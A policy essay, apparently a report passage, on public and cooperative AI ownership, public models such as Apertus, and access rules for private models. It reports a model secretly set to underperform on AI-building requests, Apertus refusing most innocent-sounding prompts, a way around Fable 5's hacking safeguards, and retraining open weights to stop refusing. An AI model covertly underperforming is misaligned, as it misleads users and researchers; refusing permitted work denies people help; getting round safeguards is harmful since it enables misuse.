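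The fear of losing to China is another reason for leaving the companies alone. Altman has described the future as a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI controlled by authoritarians. A Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper that quotes him nevertheless makes a national security case for public AI, according to Lockwood's notes on it. A government that sees AI as a military race could just as easily take over the laboratories as leave them alone. The race is a stronger objection to sharing AI across borders than to public ownership, because a country that thinks it is racing will want to keep what it owns to itself.

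### States, cooperatives and commons

Common ownership can mean ownership by a state agency, whose managers answer to elected officials, or by a cooperative, a company that its members own and control by voting. A governed commons, which its users run under their own rules, can exist regardless of who holds the legal title. A cooperative, a trust or a loose federation of universities can run one. Garrido-Merchán thinks a commons differs most clearly from a private firm or a regulator in that its users can change the rules. A firm's owners set its rules, and a regulator imposes rules by law.

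Elinor Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting commons tend to share. Garrido-Merchán applies them to AI roughly as follows.

| Ostrom's principle | For a shared AI system |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which data, weights or computing time the group shares, and who belongs to it |
| Rules that fit local conditions | People who use the system also contribute money, work or materials |
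| Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can help change them |
| Monitoring | Auditors who answer to the members check the data, the model's behavior and its energy use |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offense brings a mild penalty, such as a warning, and repeated ones cost more |
| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply |
| Right to organize | The law lets the group govern itself, for example as a trust or cooperative |
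| Nested enterprises | Small groups run their own affairs within a larger one |

Transkribus shows how some of this works in practice. When its European grants ended in 2019, the universities behind it set up a cooperative called READ-COOP. Individuals who buy a €250 share and pay an annual fee get one vote. Institutions get one vote for every four shares, up to five votes, so a rich library can invest more without taking control. The cooperative reinvests its profits and pays nothing to shareholders, according to *A cooperative to unlock our written past*. Users pay for the pages they process beyond a free allowance, and they can agree to let the cooperative use their corrected transcripts to improve the models. *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos, 2025) analyzes these models as a cultural commons and uses Ostrom's principles to suggest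 how to govern them.

The record on collective choice is mixed. Annual meetings drew an average of 42 percent of members, which is high for a cooperative, but attendance fell from 62 percent in 2020 to 29 percent in 2025 as membership grew. In October 2024 the cooperative had 227 members and 235,000 user accounts, or about one member for every thousand accounts. By February 2026 it had 271 members and more than 500,000 users, according to InovaCoop, a Brazilian source on cooperatives. Many members are universities and libraries that represent many people, but most users have no vote.

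READ-COOP also keeps its core software and models closed. Terras and colleagues explain that publishing them could invite misuse and threaten the cooperative's income. So the members own a club good, and people who can't pay may go without, much as they would with a private company's model. The cooperative gives students free credits, but common ownership hasn't removed the waste of charging for a nonrival good.

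Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no cooperative besides READ-COOP that openly develops and hosts its own AI platform for others to use. They attribute this mainly to start-up costs. Under the Austrian rules that READ-COOP's founders studied, members can sell their shares only at face value, which discourages speculation but also cuts off the venture capital that pays for most AI start-ups. Eight of the study's nine authors are members of the cooperative, and one of the paper's two reviewers did not approve it, but Terras and colleagues say that READ-COOP may be an outlier.

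Its size limits what it can build. Its directors told Park (2026), in an interview for *Bringing AI back to the community*, that they would connect the platform to existing large language models rather than build their own. Users will have to opt in before an outside company sees their documents. In the program for its 2026 conference, Transkribus also acknowledges that general models are moving into its specialty. A cooperative can govern a specialized tool well and still depend on private companies for the most powerful part of it.

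### Whether a new owner would build different tools

*AI as commons*, an essay on community control of AI, argues that a system's goals reflect the priorities of whoever controls what the economist Maximilian Kasy calls the "means of prediction." That is plausible for a social network, whose owner decides what it shows people. But an employer who buys access to a general AI model decides how to use it, even if a public owner sells that access at cost.

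A public owner would have to change the product to influence that decision. Schneier and Sanders want public laboratories to aim at making AI useful to society, and they call replacing humans with artificial general intelligence "fanciful." Progress in 2026 makes that word hard to defend, but the choice of goal matters more if replacement is achievable. A laboratory that wanted to extend nurses would test how well nurses do with and without its tool, while one that wanted to replace them would test whether the model does as well as a nurse. The laboratory extending nurses would also design for collaboration, because the interface affects how much people delegate, as Claude Code showed. And it could pay for the training that private employers underinvest in.

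All of this costs money or gives up income. If a laboratory charges by use, it earns more from an agent that works alone all day than from a tool that a nurse consults ten times a shift. A public laboratory that had to cover its costs from fees would therefore have the same incentive to favor automation. It could charge more for uses that replace people, but employers would then have a strong reason to describe replacement as assistance.

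A government that owned shares in an AI company could have even more reason to favor replacement. Schneier argues that it would tend to loosen regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and encourage AI where it isn't appropriate. He points to Norway, where he says dependence on the oil companies its public fund invests in has held back climate policy. Suppose an employer replaces a worker earning $50,000 with an AI service that earns its developer $10,000 in profit. A government that owns half of the developer gains $5,000. If it taxes wages at 25 percent and the worker soon finds a job at $40,000, it loses $2,500 in tax, for a net gain of $2,500. If the worker stays unemployed, it loses $12,500 in tax, for a net loss of $7,500. A finance ministry might notice that loss, but the managers of the fund holding the shares would see only the $5,000 gain.

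Public employers and cooperatives face budget pressure too. The Postal Service did when it replaced its address clerks. In the earlier example of the $25 machine, replacing the worker saved the employer $5 an hour and cost the worker $10. A government that employs the worker and taxes pay at 25 percent also loses $2.50 in tax, so it still gains $2.50 while the worker loses $7.50 after tax. Among cooperatives, READ-COOP cut its staff slightly in early 2024, which brought personnel costs down from 85 to 70 percent of turnover.

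Owners have the best reason to make a tool extend workers when they use it in their own work. READ-COOP tests mock-ups of new features with its members, and its users can correct transcripts and train models on the handwriting they study. A cooperative of nurses or electricians might make similar choices. But this kind of ownership protects only the members. A historian who belongs to READ-COOP gains from software that reads old letters, while someone paid to transcribe them may lose work and has no vote unless they join. Furendal sees the same limit in cooperatives of AI engineers, which would serve their own employees but not the people their products displace.

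## Public compute and publicly built models

READ-COOP, the cooperative behind Transkribus, relies on outside companies for large language models because it is too small to build its own. Governments have supercomputers and tax revenue, and several now use them to train models or to give researchers and small firms computing time. Supporters call this "public AI." They want governments to build or pay for alternatives to AI companies' products and keep them open to everyone. Most don't want the state to take over the existing companies.

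In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) set three conditions for AI to count as public: everyone can use it on equal terms, it serves a public goal that companies neglect, and a public body funds, runs or at least oversees it.

### A plan for chips, data and models

Sieker and colleagues rate AI projects by how public they are and propose a plan for making more of them public. They divide AI into compute, data and models, and find a different bottleneck in each.

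Compute depends on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs about €350 million. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for advanced logic chips. Developers mostly program AI chips with CUDA, software that runs only on Nvidia's hardware. No government can soon replace all of these suppliers, so Sieker and colleagues recommend partnerships with companies. They want governments to find out who needs computing time before buying chips, and to attach conditions to the use of that time, such as publishing the resulting model.

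Data is a bottleneck because companies keep their best collections private and more and more websites refuse to let AI developers copy their content. There is also no strong model that is fully open, meaning that its developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. Small teams usually start from weights released by a company such as Meta or Alibaba, and can't check what went into them. Training a model from scratch is expensive, and the result soon goes out of date.

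Sieker and colleagues want governments to maintain at least one "capstone model" that is permanently open and stays close to the best private models. Smaller models for particular languages or fields would accompany it. Governments would also have to pay to run the capstone model every year.

The same plan calls a race against the commercial laboratories unrealistic, which is hard to reconcile with its goal of a model that stays near the best. Sieker and colleagues hope that cheaper methods, above all distillation, will close the gap. But they say the small models made this way compete with earlier generations of large ones. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, and private companies build most of those, so a public laboratory that depended on it would always trail another developer.

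There are several proposals for who should develop publicly built models. One is a British AI corporation modeled on the BBC, with some independence from the government of the day, which would partly address the fear that officials could make a public chatbot flatter them. Another is a central laboratory like CERN, the European physics center. A third is an "Airbus for AI" that pools the efforts of several countries' laboratories and companies. Sieker and colleagues don't choose among them.

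### Weights need somewhere to run

Even after a government trains and publishes a model, most people lack the chips and engineers to run it. Tan and colleagues note that companies also keep secret much of the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. When many hosts run an open model, each keeps its own records of what users asked and liked, so nobody has enough to improve the next version.

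Running a model can quickly use as much computing as training it did. Suppose, as a made-up example, that training takes 2 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) and that a chip can produce 1,000 answers an hour. If a million people each ask ten questions a day, answering them takes 10,000 chip-hours a day, which adds up to the training total after 200 days.

For this reason Tan and colleagues want public money to pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. The first objection they answer is that companies already offer good models cheaply or for free. They reply that "access is not governance," since a company can raise its price or change its terms. This reply is strong for models that people use through a company's website, but weaker for published weights, because there a company can only stop publishing new ones.

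Another objection is that public technology projects are often slow and wasteful. Tan and colleagues point to three famous successes, GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, but a fair test would also count the projects that failed. Their better answer is that public money can go to nonprofits and universities that already do the work. They also expect companies such as Meta to benefit if governments subsidize running open models. That may win the companies' support, but taxpayers would be paying to make a private company's model more popular.

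Joshua Tan, the lead author, helps run the Public AI Inference Utility, a service that puts the idea into practice. It launched on September 2, 2025, to give people around the world access to Apertus, a Swiss public model. Anyone can chat with the smaller version without logging in. Public AI lists Amazon Web Services among its partners, along with the Swiss and Australian national supercomputing centers, so even this service depends partly on one of the largest private cloud companies. Public AI has asked volunteers to help write its software. Its announcement of the newest Apertus models, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), does not include the number of users.

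### What governments have started

Most public programs provide computing time, and fewer produce models. The funding figures below are commitments or proposals, and not all of the money has been spent.

| Program | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | 19 sites, the largest with up to 25,000 chips | Selected between December 2024 and late 2025 |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five, with more than 100,000 chips each and a €20 billion fund | Planned, as of January 2026 |
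| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | Nearly €40 million over three years | Began in early 2025 |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | $2.6 billion over six years, proposed in 2023 | Pilot began in January 2024 |
| CalCompute (California) | No budget in its founding law | Law signed in September 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years | Approved in March 2024 |

The AI factories are European supercomputing centers that have added AI chips. They give start-ups and small firms free computing time, according to the European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape*. The Latvian company Tilde used 2 million chip-hours on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland to train an open model with 30 billion weights. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, also used LUMI to train its first fully open OLMo model.

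The gigafactories would be much larger. Tarkowski and Sieker note that the EU's strategies give them conflicting purposes. In one, a few large laboratories are expected to keep each site busy training models, while in the other, many industries share the sites. Europe has only one laboratory, Mistral, that might need so much capacity. Mistral built the only two European models among the 33 that had crossed a common threshold for very large training runs by June 2025. Tarkowski and Sieker would therefore open the gigafactories to many kinds of users, including public agencies, and use the sites to run open models as well as train them.

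The conditions attached to public computing time also affect who can use the resulting models. In 2025 an EU contest awarded four companies €1 million and 8 million hours of computing time. In return, they had to publish either their findings or their models, and they could license the models for noncommercial use only. Under such a license, a hospital's software supplier couldn't build a product on a model that taxpayers had helped fund.

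In the United States, a federal task force designed the National AI Research Resource to give academics the chips and data that private laboratories have. The pilot relies heavily on computing time and other help from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Tan and colleagues classify it and IndiaAI as outsourced provision, in which the government contracts with private companies instead of owning the machines. IndiaAI pays private providers to rent chips to start-ups and researchers at a reduced price. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, asks a group of experts to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, by January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it.

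Singapore's SEA-LION project takes a cheaper approach, adapting existing open models to Southeast Asian languages such as Burmese, Khmer and Tamil, which the leading companies have tended to neglect in their models.

### Apertus

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus with funding from the Swiss Confederation. They released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026, each in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Apertus is unusually well documented, and its developers publish the weights, data, code and a charter of the values they want the model to follow. They train only on openly available data and leave out websites that refuse AI crawlers, including pages copied before the refusal.

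Training the first version took several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second project received 9 million chip-hours but used only about 2 million for the main training runs. The rest covered things like experiments, later stages of training, tests and idle time. A government that budgeted only for the final run would therefore run out of money early.

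The developers also had to share their supercomputer. For about two weeks another project needed all of it, so training continued only at night and on weekends. Apertus in turn leaves less computing time for other scientists. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged a debate about this in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

Xu and colleagues tested the larger Apertus 1.5 against open-weight company models from about the same time. All the models answered without extra step-by-step reasoning. The scores are percentages.

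| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion weights) | Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion) | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 32.1 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Short programming problems | 70.3 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Knowledge tested in many languages | 66.5 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| Knowledge about Switzerland | 69.8 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Following instructions | 87.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |

Random guessing would score 25 percent on the science questions, which have four options each. The private models outperform Apertus at less than half its size, and the companies' best closed models are stronger still. Google's model even does better than Apertus on knowledge of Switzerland.

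The limits on training data probably explain part of the gap, and Swissinfo quotes a SEA-LION developer saying that full openness reduces performance. But K2-V2, a fully open model of the same size from a university in Abu Dhabi, scored 54.2 percent on the science questions. It was far worse at following instructions, at 31.1 percent.

Apertus also makes things up. On short factual questions, the larger model answered incorrectly 59.6 percent of the time and correctly 23.3 percent of the time, and it declined to answer the rest. It can also be too cautious, refusing 67.6 percent of a set of prompts that sound harmful but are mostly innocent.

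Apertus does much better at a task its developers singled out, translating from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. Bilingual judges rated the translations from 0 to 100. The smaller Apertus model averaged 77.1. EuroLLM, an open European model almost three times its size, averaged 3.5, and a small model from Mistral got zero. The judges were the developers and people they knew, but they weren't told which model had written which translation.

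By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times, and Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 organizations that had deployed it. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download a model repeatedly and never build anything with it. The canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of official documents to Apertus, partly because its migration office handles sensitive papers that it doesn't want to send to a commercial provider. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus for a service answering residents' questions and found that the answers too often went beyond the sources. It hasn't used the model for clients.

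### Public budgets and company budgets

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

OpenEuroLLM's three-year budget equals about an hour of the four companies' spending. A year of the proposed National AI Research Resource, at $433 million, equals a little over nine hours. The EU's €20 billion fund is meant to cover about a third of the cost of the gigafactories, which implies a total of about €60 billion, or roughly $70 billion. The four companies spent that much in about nine weeks.

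This comparison overstates the gap in one respect, because company spending also pays for cloud services, advertising systems and answers for paying customers. Training costs are a closer match. Assuming $3 per chip-hour, the 9 million chip-hours for Apertus 1.5 would be worth $27 million. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $190 million, about seven times as much. Sieker and colleagues cite research finding that the cost of training the leading models had been growing 2.5-fold each year. If that continued, training a leading model in 2026 would cost almost $3 billion, or about 110 times as much as Apertus.

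Europe could supply the compute for such a run, since one gigafactory with 100,000 chips would deliver the 9 million chip-hours in less than four days. But a laboratory also needs experienced staff and good data. Tarkowski and Sieker add that money spent on AI can't be spent on anything else, and they consider the benefits of AI unproven. Some of those benefits are clearer in late 2026 than when they wrote in January, particularly in software and mathematics, but that doesn't show that a government should train its own model to get them.

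### How good a public model has to be

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project's goal is trustworthy AI that organizations can build on. Its developers don't try to match the best private models, so the case for Apertus depends on what a weaker model is useful for.

A public model could hold down the price of private ones by giving buyers a fallback. Suppose a private assistant is worth 100 a month to a clinic, while a public model is worth 60 and costs 10 to run. The clinic gains 50 by using the public model, so the private company can charge at most 50. If the public model falls behind until it is worth only 20, the company can charge up to 90. A public model can therefore limit prices without being the best, but only if it keeps improving.

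Free weights from companies can limit prices in the same way. If a company publishes a model that is worth 80 to the clinic and also costs 10 to run, the private assistant can't cost more than 30, whether or not the public model exists. As long as companies keep releasing strong weights, a weaker public model is mostly insurance in case they stop. It has some value even now, because a country can't quickly assemble a team that knows how to train large models. SATW considers educating specialists one of the main purposes of Apertus.

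How far a public model can acceptably lag behind the best models depends on how fast the technology advances. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that works with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. In two years, METR's time horizon would grow about a hundredfold at its recent pace, and more than thirteenfold at the slower pace METR measured over a longer period. Gains in ordinary work may be smaller, but a two-year lag is probably a bigger disadvantage than it used to be. Sieker and colleagues want public strategy to treat AI as a "normal technology" that changes society gradually. On that view, a lag looks less serious than it does if progress continues at this pace.

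A public model could also serve as a yardstick. Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power plants to show what electricity really cost, so that people could tell whether private utilities were overcharging. In EPFL's *Apertus*, Tan likewise compares public AI with highways, water and electricity. But electricity is the same whoever generates it, while models differ in quality, so the cost of a model two years behind is a poor guide to a fair price for the best one. Apertus is more useful as a yardstick for openness. Its developers publish its energy use and failures, and researchers can examine copies saved during training to see when an unwanted behavior first appears. But they can't use it to study abilities or dangers that only stronger models have.

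The best case for a public model much weaker than the top ones is that it can do work companies neglect. Sursilvan translation is one example, and Sweden trained its own model, GPT-SW3, because early versions of ChatGPT were poor at Swedish. But companies' models may come to do this work well too, because general models get better at many languages as they improve overall, and the results on Swiss knowledge suggest that national models can lose their home advantage. A more lasting reason is that agencies have some documents they can't send abroad, though an agency can also run a company's published weights on its own machines. It would need Apertus in particular only if it had to know what data the model was trained on.

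### Tools for workers

Public AI strategies seldom mention strengthening workers. One exception is a program recommended by Sieker and colleagues, in which Gooey.ai helps organizations build AI assistants for farmers, nurses, technicians and other frontline staff. The organizations can start from existing models, which makes the program far cheaper than a capstone model and closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to buy for hospitals and schools.

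The conditions that Tarkowski and Sieker set for public AI don't address whether a system assists workers or replaces them. A system could be open to everyone, serve a public goal and answer to a public body, and still do a clerk's whole job. They criticize Apply AI, an EU plan to spend more than €1 billion on speeding up AI adoption in 11 sectors, because the money may end up subsidizing private firms. Another concern is that the plan could speed up the replacement of workers as well as assistance to them.

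People already use Apertus both to automate tasks and to help workers do more. The canton of Ticino uses it to automate translation, though neither EPFL nor Swissinfo reports how this affects the canton's translators. Bajour, a news site in Basel, built a tool on Apertus that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts to help reporters catch politicians contradicting themselves. EPFL says this would otherwise take days of manual research, which suggests reporters seldom did it before.

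The developers couldn't have prevented either use, because anyone may download the model. A government has more influence when it pays for an application. It could, for example, give free computing time only to companies that publish tests of how well workers perform with and without their tools. Such a condition would have little effect on a general model, which others can use for different purposes.

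## Access to privately built models

Even with Apertus and its successors available, most people who use AI at work will probably keep using models that companies build. Governments and companies can widen access to those models without changing who owns them. The mildest way is to pay for more people to use them, and the most forceful is to require owners by law to share the models themselves.

### Paying for more people's use

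In February 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with Estonia to give secondary school students and teachers ChatGPT Edu, starting with 10th and 11th graders that September. Deals like this can be efficient if the government pays a flat fee toward training and then only the compute cost of each use, as in the pricing example. The risk is that schools will build their lessons around one product and the company can then ask for more money at renewal.

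A national buyer can also influence the design. The Turkish trial gives an education ministry reason to insist on a chatbot that offers hints instead of answers. But a deal for schools doesn't help small firms or midcareer bookkeepers, who get the free versions on whatever terms the companies choose.

Researchers also depend on those terms. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it had set the model to do worse on some requests about building highly capable AI, without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile," according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic soon changed the model so that it now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user either way. Before that change, a researcher testing the model on such requests could have mistaken its reduced performance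 for its real ability.

*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) instead proposes legally requiring the leading laboratories to publish a small model built like their large one but capped at a fraction of its size. Researchers could study its inner workings and apply what they learned to the large model. The proposal would delay release to address security concerns. A small firm might also get a useful free model, though a much weaker one than the laboratories sell.

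### Equal terms for every customer

Railroads and telephone companies have long been common carriers, which must serve anyone who pays, on reasonable terms. Net neutrality rules similarly barred broadband providers from slowing or blocking some websites to favor others. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose similar rules for companies that sell access to AI models. A provider could not unjustly discriminate in price, speed or quality between similar customers, and it would have to treat its own products like everyone else's. Their paper, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes sample legislation. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) also call for such rules in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015.

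Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent ran by default on a version of an Anthropic model. When reports appeared that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access. Anthropic's executives said openly that they didn't want to help their chief competitor. Windsurf also competed with Claude Code, which gave Anthropic a second reason. Ramzanali and Rajan see a less visible version of the same conflict in legal software. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in the firm Harvey, and they note that no law stops OpenAI from favoring Harvey over its rivals.

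Charging every firm the same price for a model may not protect a small firm from a model owner that also competes with it. Suppose both sell accountants an assistant for $35 a month. The owner charges everyone $30 for the model, which costs it $10 to run, and each seller has $8 of other costs. The small firm loses $3 on every customer. The owner's assistant division also loses $3 on paper, but the company earns $17 overall. To prevent this, a regulator would have to control the model's price as well as price differences between buyers, as regulators do for electricity. This would be much harder for models because they change every few months.

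Competition may make neutrality rules unnecessary. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half in late 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40 percent, so customers can evidently switch. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short-lived monopolies can still do lasting damage, since a start-up may not survive a few bad months. Both points seem right, and they suggest that requiring providers to give notice before cutting off a customer would achieve much of the benefit of neutrality rules with less burden.

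A neutrality law would do little for workers directly, because it would protect a start-up that builds software to replace electricians as much as one that builds tools for them.

### Taking an assistant's memory to a new job

Many AI assistants now remember their users' projects, preferences and past conversations. A bookkeeper may spend two years teaching an assistant how each client likes their reports, then lose all of it when changing jobs or providers. A workshop paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argues that knowing each user over a long time is becoming a more durable advantage for companies than network size, and calls for personal memory that people can take with them.

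A bill introduced in Kentucky in February 2026, *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (Kentucky General Assembly, 2026), would create such a right. It would give an AI company five business days to hand over a user's prompts, conversations, files and preferences in a portable form. The company would also have to build a connection that let the user share them continuously with another assistant. The state's attorney general could seek up to $7,500 for each violation that continued after a 30-day warning. Utah passed the first "digital choice" law in 2025, for social media, and several other legislatures were considering similar bills, according to Stout's somewhat skeptical *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending* (2026).

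The Kentucky bill has two gaps that matter for workers. It defines a user as someone who uses a social media service, so a person who only uses an AI assistant might have no claim. It also builds on the state's consumer privacy law, and such laws usually exclude people acting as employees. A worker might therefore be able to move the memory from a personal account but not from one the employer pays for.

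Employers have a real interest in what the bookkeeper's assistant remembers, because that includes clients' finances. But if the employer keeps everything, it owns know-how that used to leave with the worker, which is how Brynjolfsson expects workers to lose bargaining power. A fair rule would have to separate the clients' figures from the bookkeeper's methods, and the two are thoroughly mixed in a record of conversations. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) proposes a technical standard on behalf of the software company MacPaw. Such a standard would help workers move the assistant's memory, but it can't settle which parts they should be allowed to take.

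A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would let people use an AI agent of their choice on large platforms. A self-employed electrician, for example, could order parts on Amazon with that agent instead of Amazon's own. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* compares this to the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change carriers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep records of what they did for the user.

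### Released weights in late 2026

A firm that has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need the developer's permission to keep using them. The research group Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its index of overall ability was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The length of the tasks AI models can complete, as measured by METR, has recently doubled in slightly less than four months, so the best closed models should manage tasks about twice as long as the best open-weight ones can. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months as of October.

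Chinese developers lead in open models. Lambert (2026) noted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* in February that every open model people had been excited about in the past year came from China, while earlier ones had almost always come from Meta. The United States and Europe have since produced stronger releases. The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October, and Amazon (2026) released Ergo, its first open-weight language model, on December 1. Amazon's announcement includes these scores, where higher is better.

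| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | GLM 5.3 (China) | Ergo (US) | Mistral Large 4 (France) | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 89.0 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Coding (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 63.3 | 36.9 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 65.2 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 5.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
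| Very long tasks (Amazon's own test) | 13.1 | 9.7 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best open-weight score on 8 of the 12 tests that Amazon reports. Ergo leads on the other four, three of which Amazon designed. Companies' own comparisons should be read with some caution. In October, Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding and reported a score of 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Amazon measured 30.1 percent on the same test.

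Open models perform nearly as well as closed ones on short professional tasks but far worse on very long ones. A worker mostly needs help with part of a job, while an employer who wants to replace the worker needs a system that can run alone for a long time. Open models may therefore be somewhat better at assisting workers than at replacing them for now. This difference will shrink if open models keep following the progress of closed ones.

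Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That is roughly 6 million chip-hours, less than the 9 million that the publicly built Apertus 1.5 received. Mistral's chips were newer and its figure may leave out experiments, but the comparison suggests that public laboratories lack more than computing time.

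A small firm can rarely run such a model itself. The smallest version of Ergo is a 626-gigabyte file, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Ergo* (2026), so just holding it takes several expensive chips. Most small firms would rent it. Amazon charges $1 for each million tokens (word fragments) that Ergo reads and $3 for each million it writes, compared with $8 and $40 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $1.30 with Ergo and $12 with Fable, if both need the same number of tokens.

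These releases are all voluntary, and a company's reasons for them can change. Meta, which had led the field, launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights, though an open version followed. Amazon gains from Ergo partly because it sells the computers that run it.

### Making owners license their models

World trade rules let a government authorize a local manufacturer to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, as long as the owner is paid. A compulsory license for AI would similarly let other companies host a private model in return for a royalty. The idea has hardly moved beyond discussion. Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* (2025) explains that India's proposed mandatory license covers the works that developers train on, not the models. The analog-model proposal comes closest, but it would force the release of only a small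 model.

Models are harder to license than drugs. A drug patent publicly describes the invention, so the government only has to permit copying. A model's weights are secret, so the company would have to hand over the file and the software that runs it, and any host that received the file could leak it.

The gain from a license may also be modest. In the pricing example, competing hosts that paid the developer a royalty of 40 per use would charge 50, which just covers all costs and is only 5 less than the monopolist's price. A lower royalty would reduce the price further but leave the developer with a loss. A license therefore does little more than prevent excess profit unless taxpayers also cover part of the training cost.

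### Models for chosen partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software that the company didn't offer it to the public. About 50 organizations got access through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more to join.

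European governments objected that they had been left out. The Next Web reports that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and public agencies use every day, and that no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access. Around the beginning of June, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA began testing only about three months later, without the latest version, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

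The US government then began deciding some of who could use the models. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking and dangerous biology. Three days later, after Amazon told the White House about a way around the safeguards, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos again (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). OpenAI's Sam Altman supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers."

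The episode raises two separate complaints. One is that the choice left out others with as good a claim to access as those it included, such as a European bank running the same software as an American one. The other is that nobody outside a company and a few government offices had any part in choosing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, makes the second complaint, and published rules would answer much of it.

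Anthropic has moved some way in that direction. Organizations can now apply for Mythos 5.2, released in November, through programs for security work and the life sciences, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A three-person security consultancy can therefore apply, but a general software firm can't and has to use Fable. A neutrality law could go further by requiring the company to publish its criteria and treat similar applicants alike, without requiring it to serve everyone.

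American policy has become less open in the meantime. An executive order of June 2 set up a system in which developers may voluntarily submit models for security review before release. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that within weeks the government had used the system to shape the release of two leading models. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only.

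### Misuse and the power of secrecy

The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can take them back. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours of an order, but Amazon could not withdraw Ergo that way. A closed model's owner can also watch for abuse and close accounts, while anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 97 percent of malicious hacking requests, which protects against misuse of the model as released but not of modified versions.

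Evidence of the danger has grown this year. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could use published fixes to the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 for each version attacked. Researchers ran these tests, but a criminal could download the same model.

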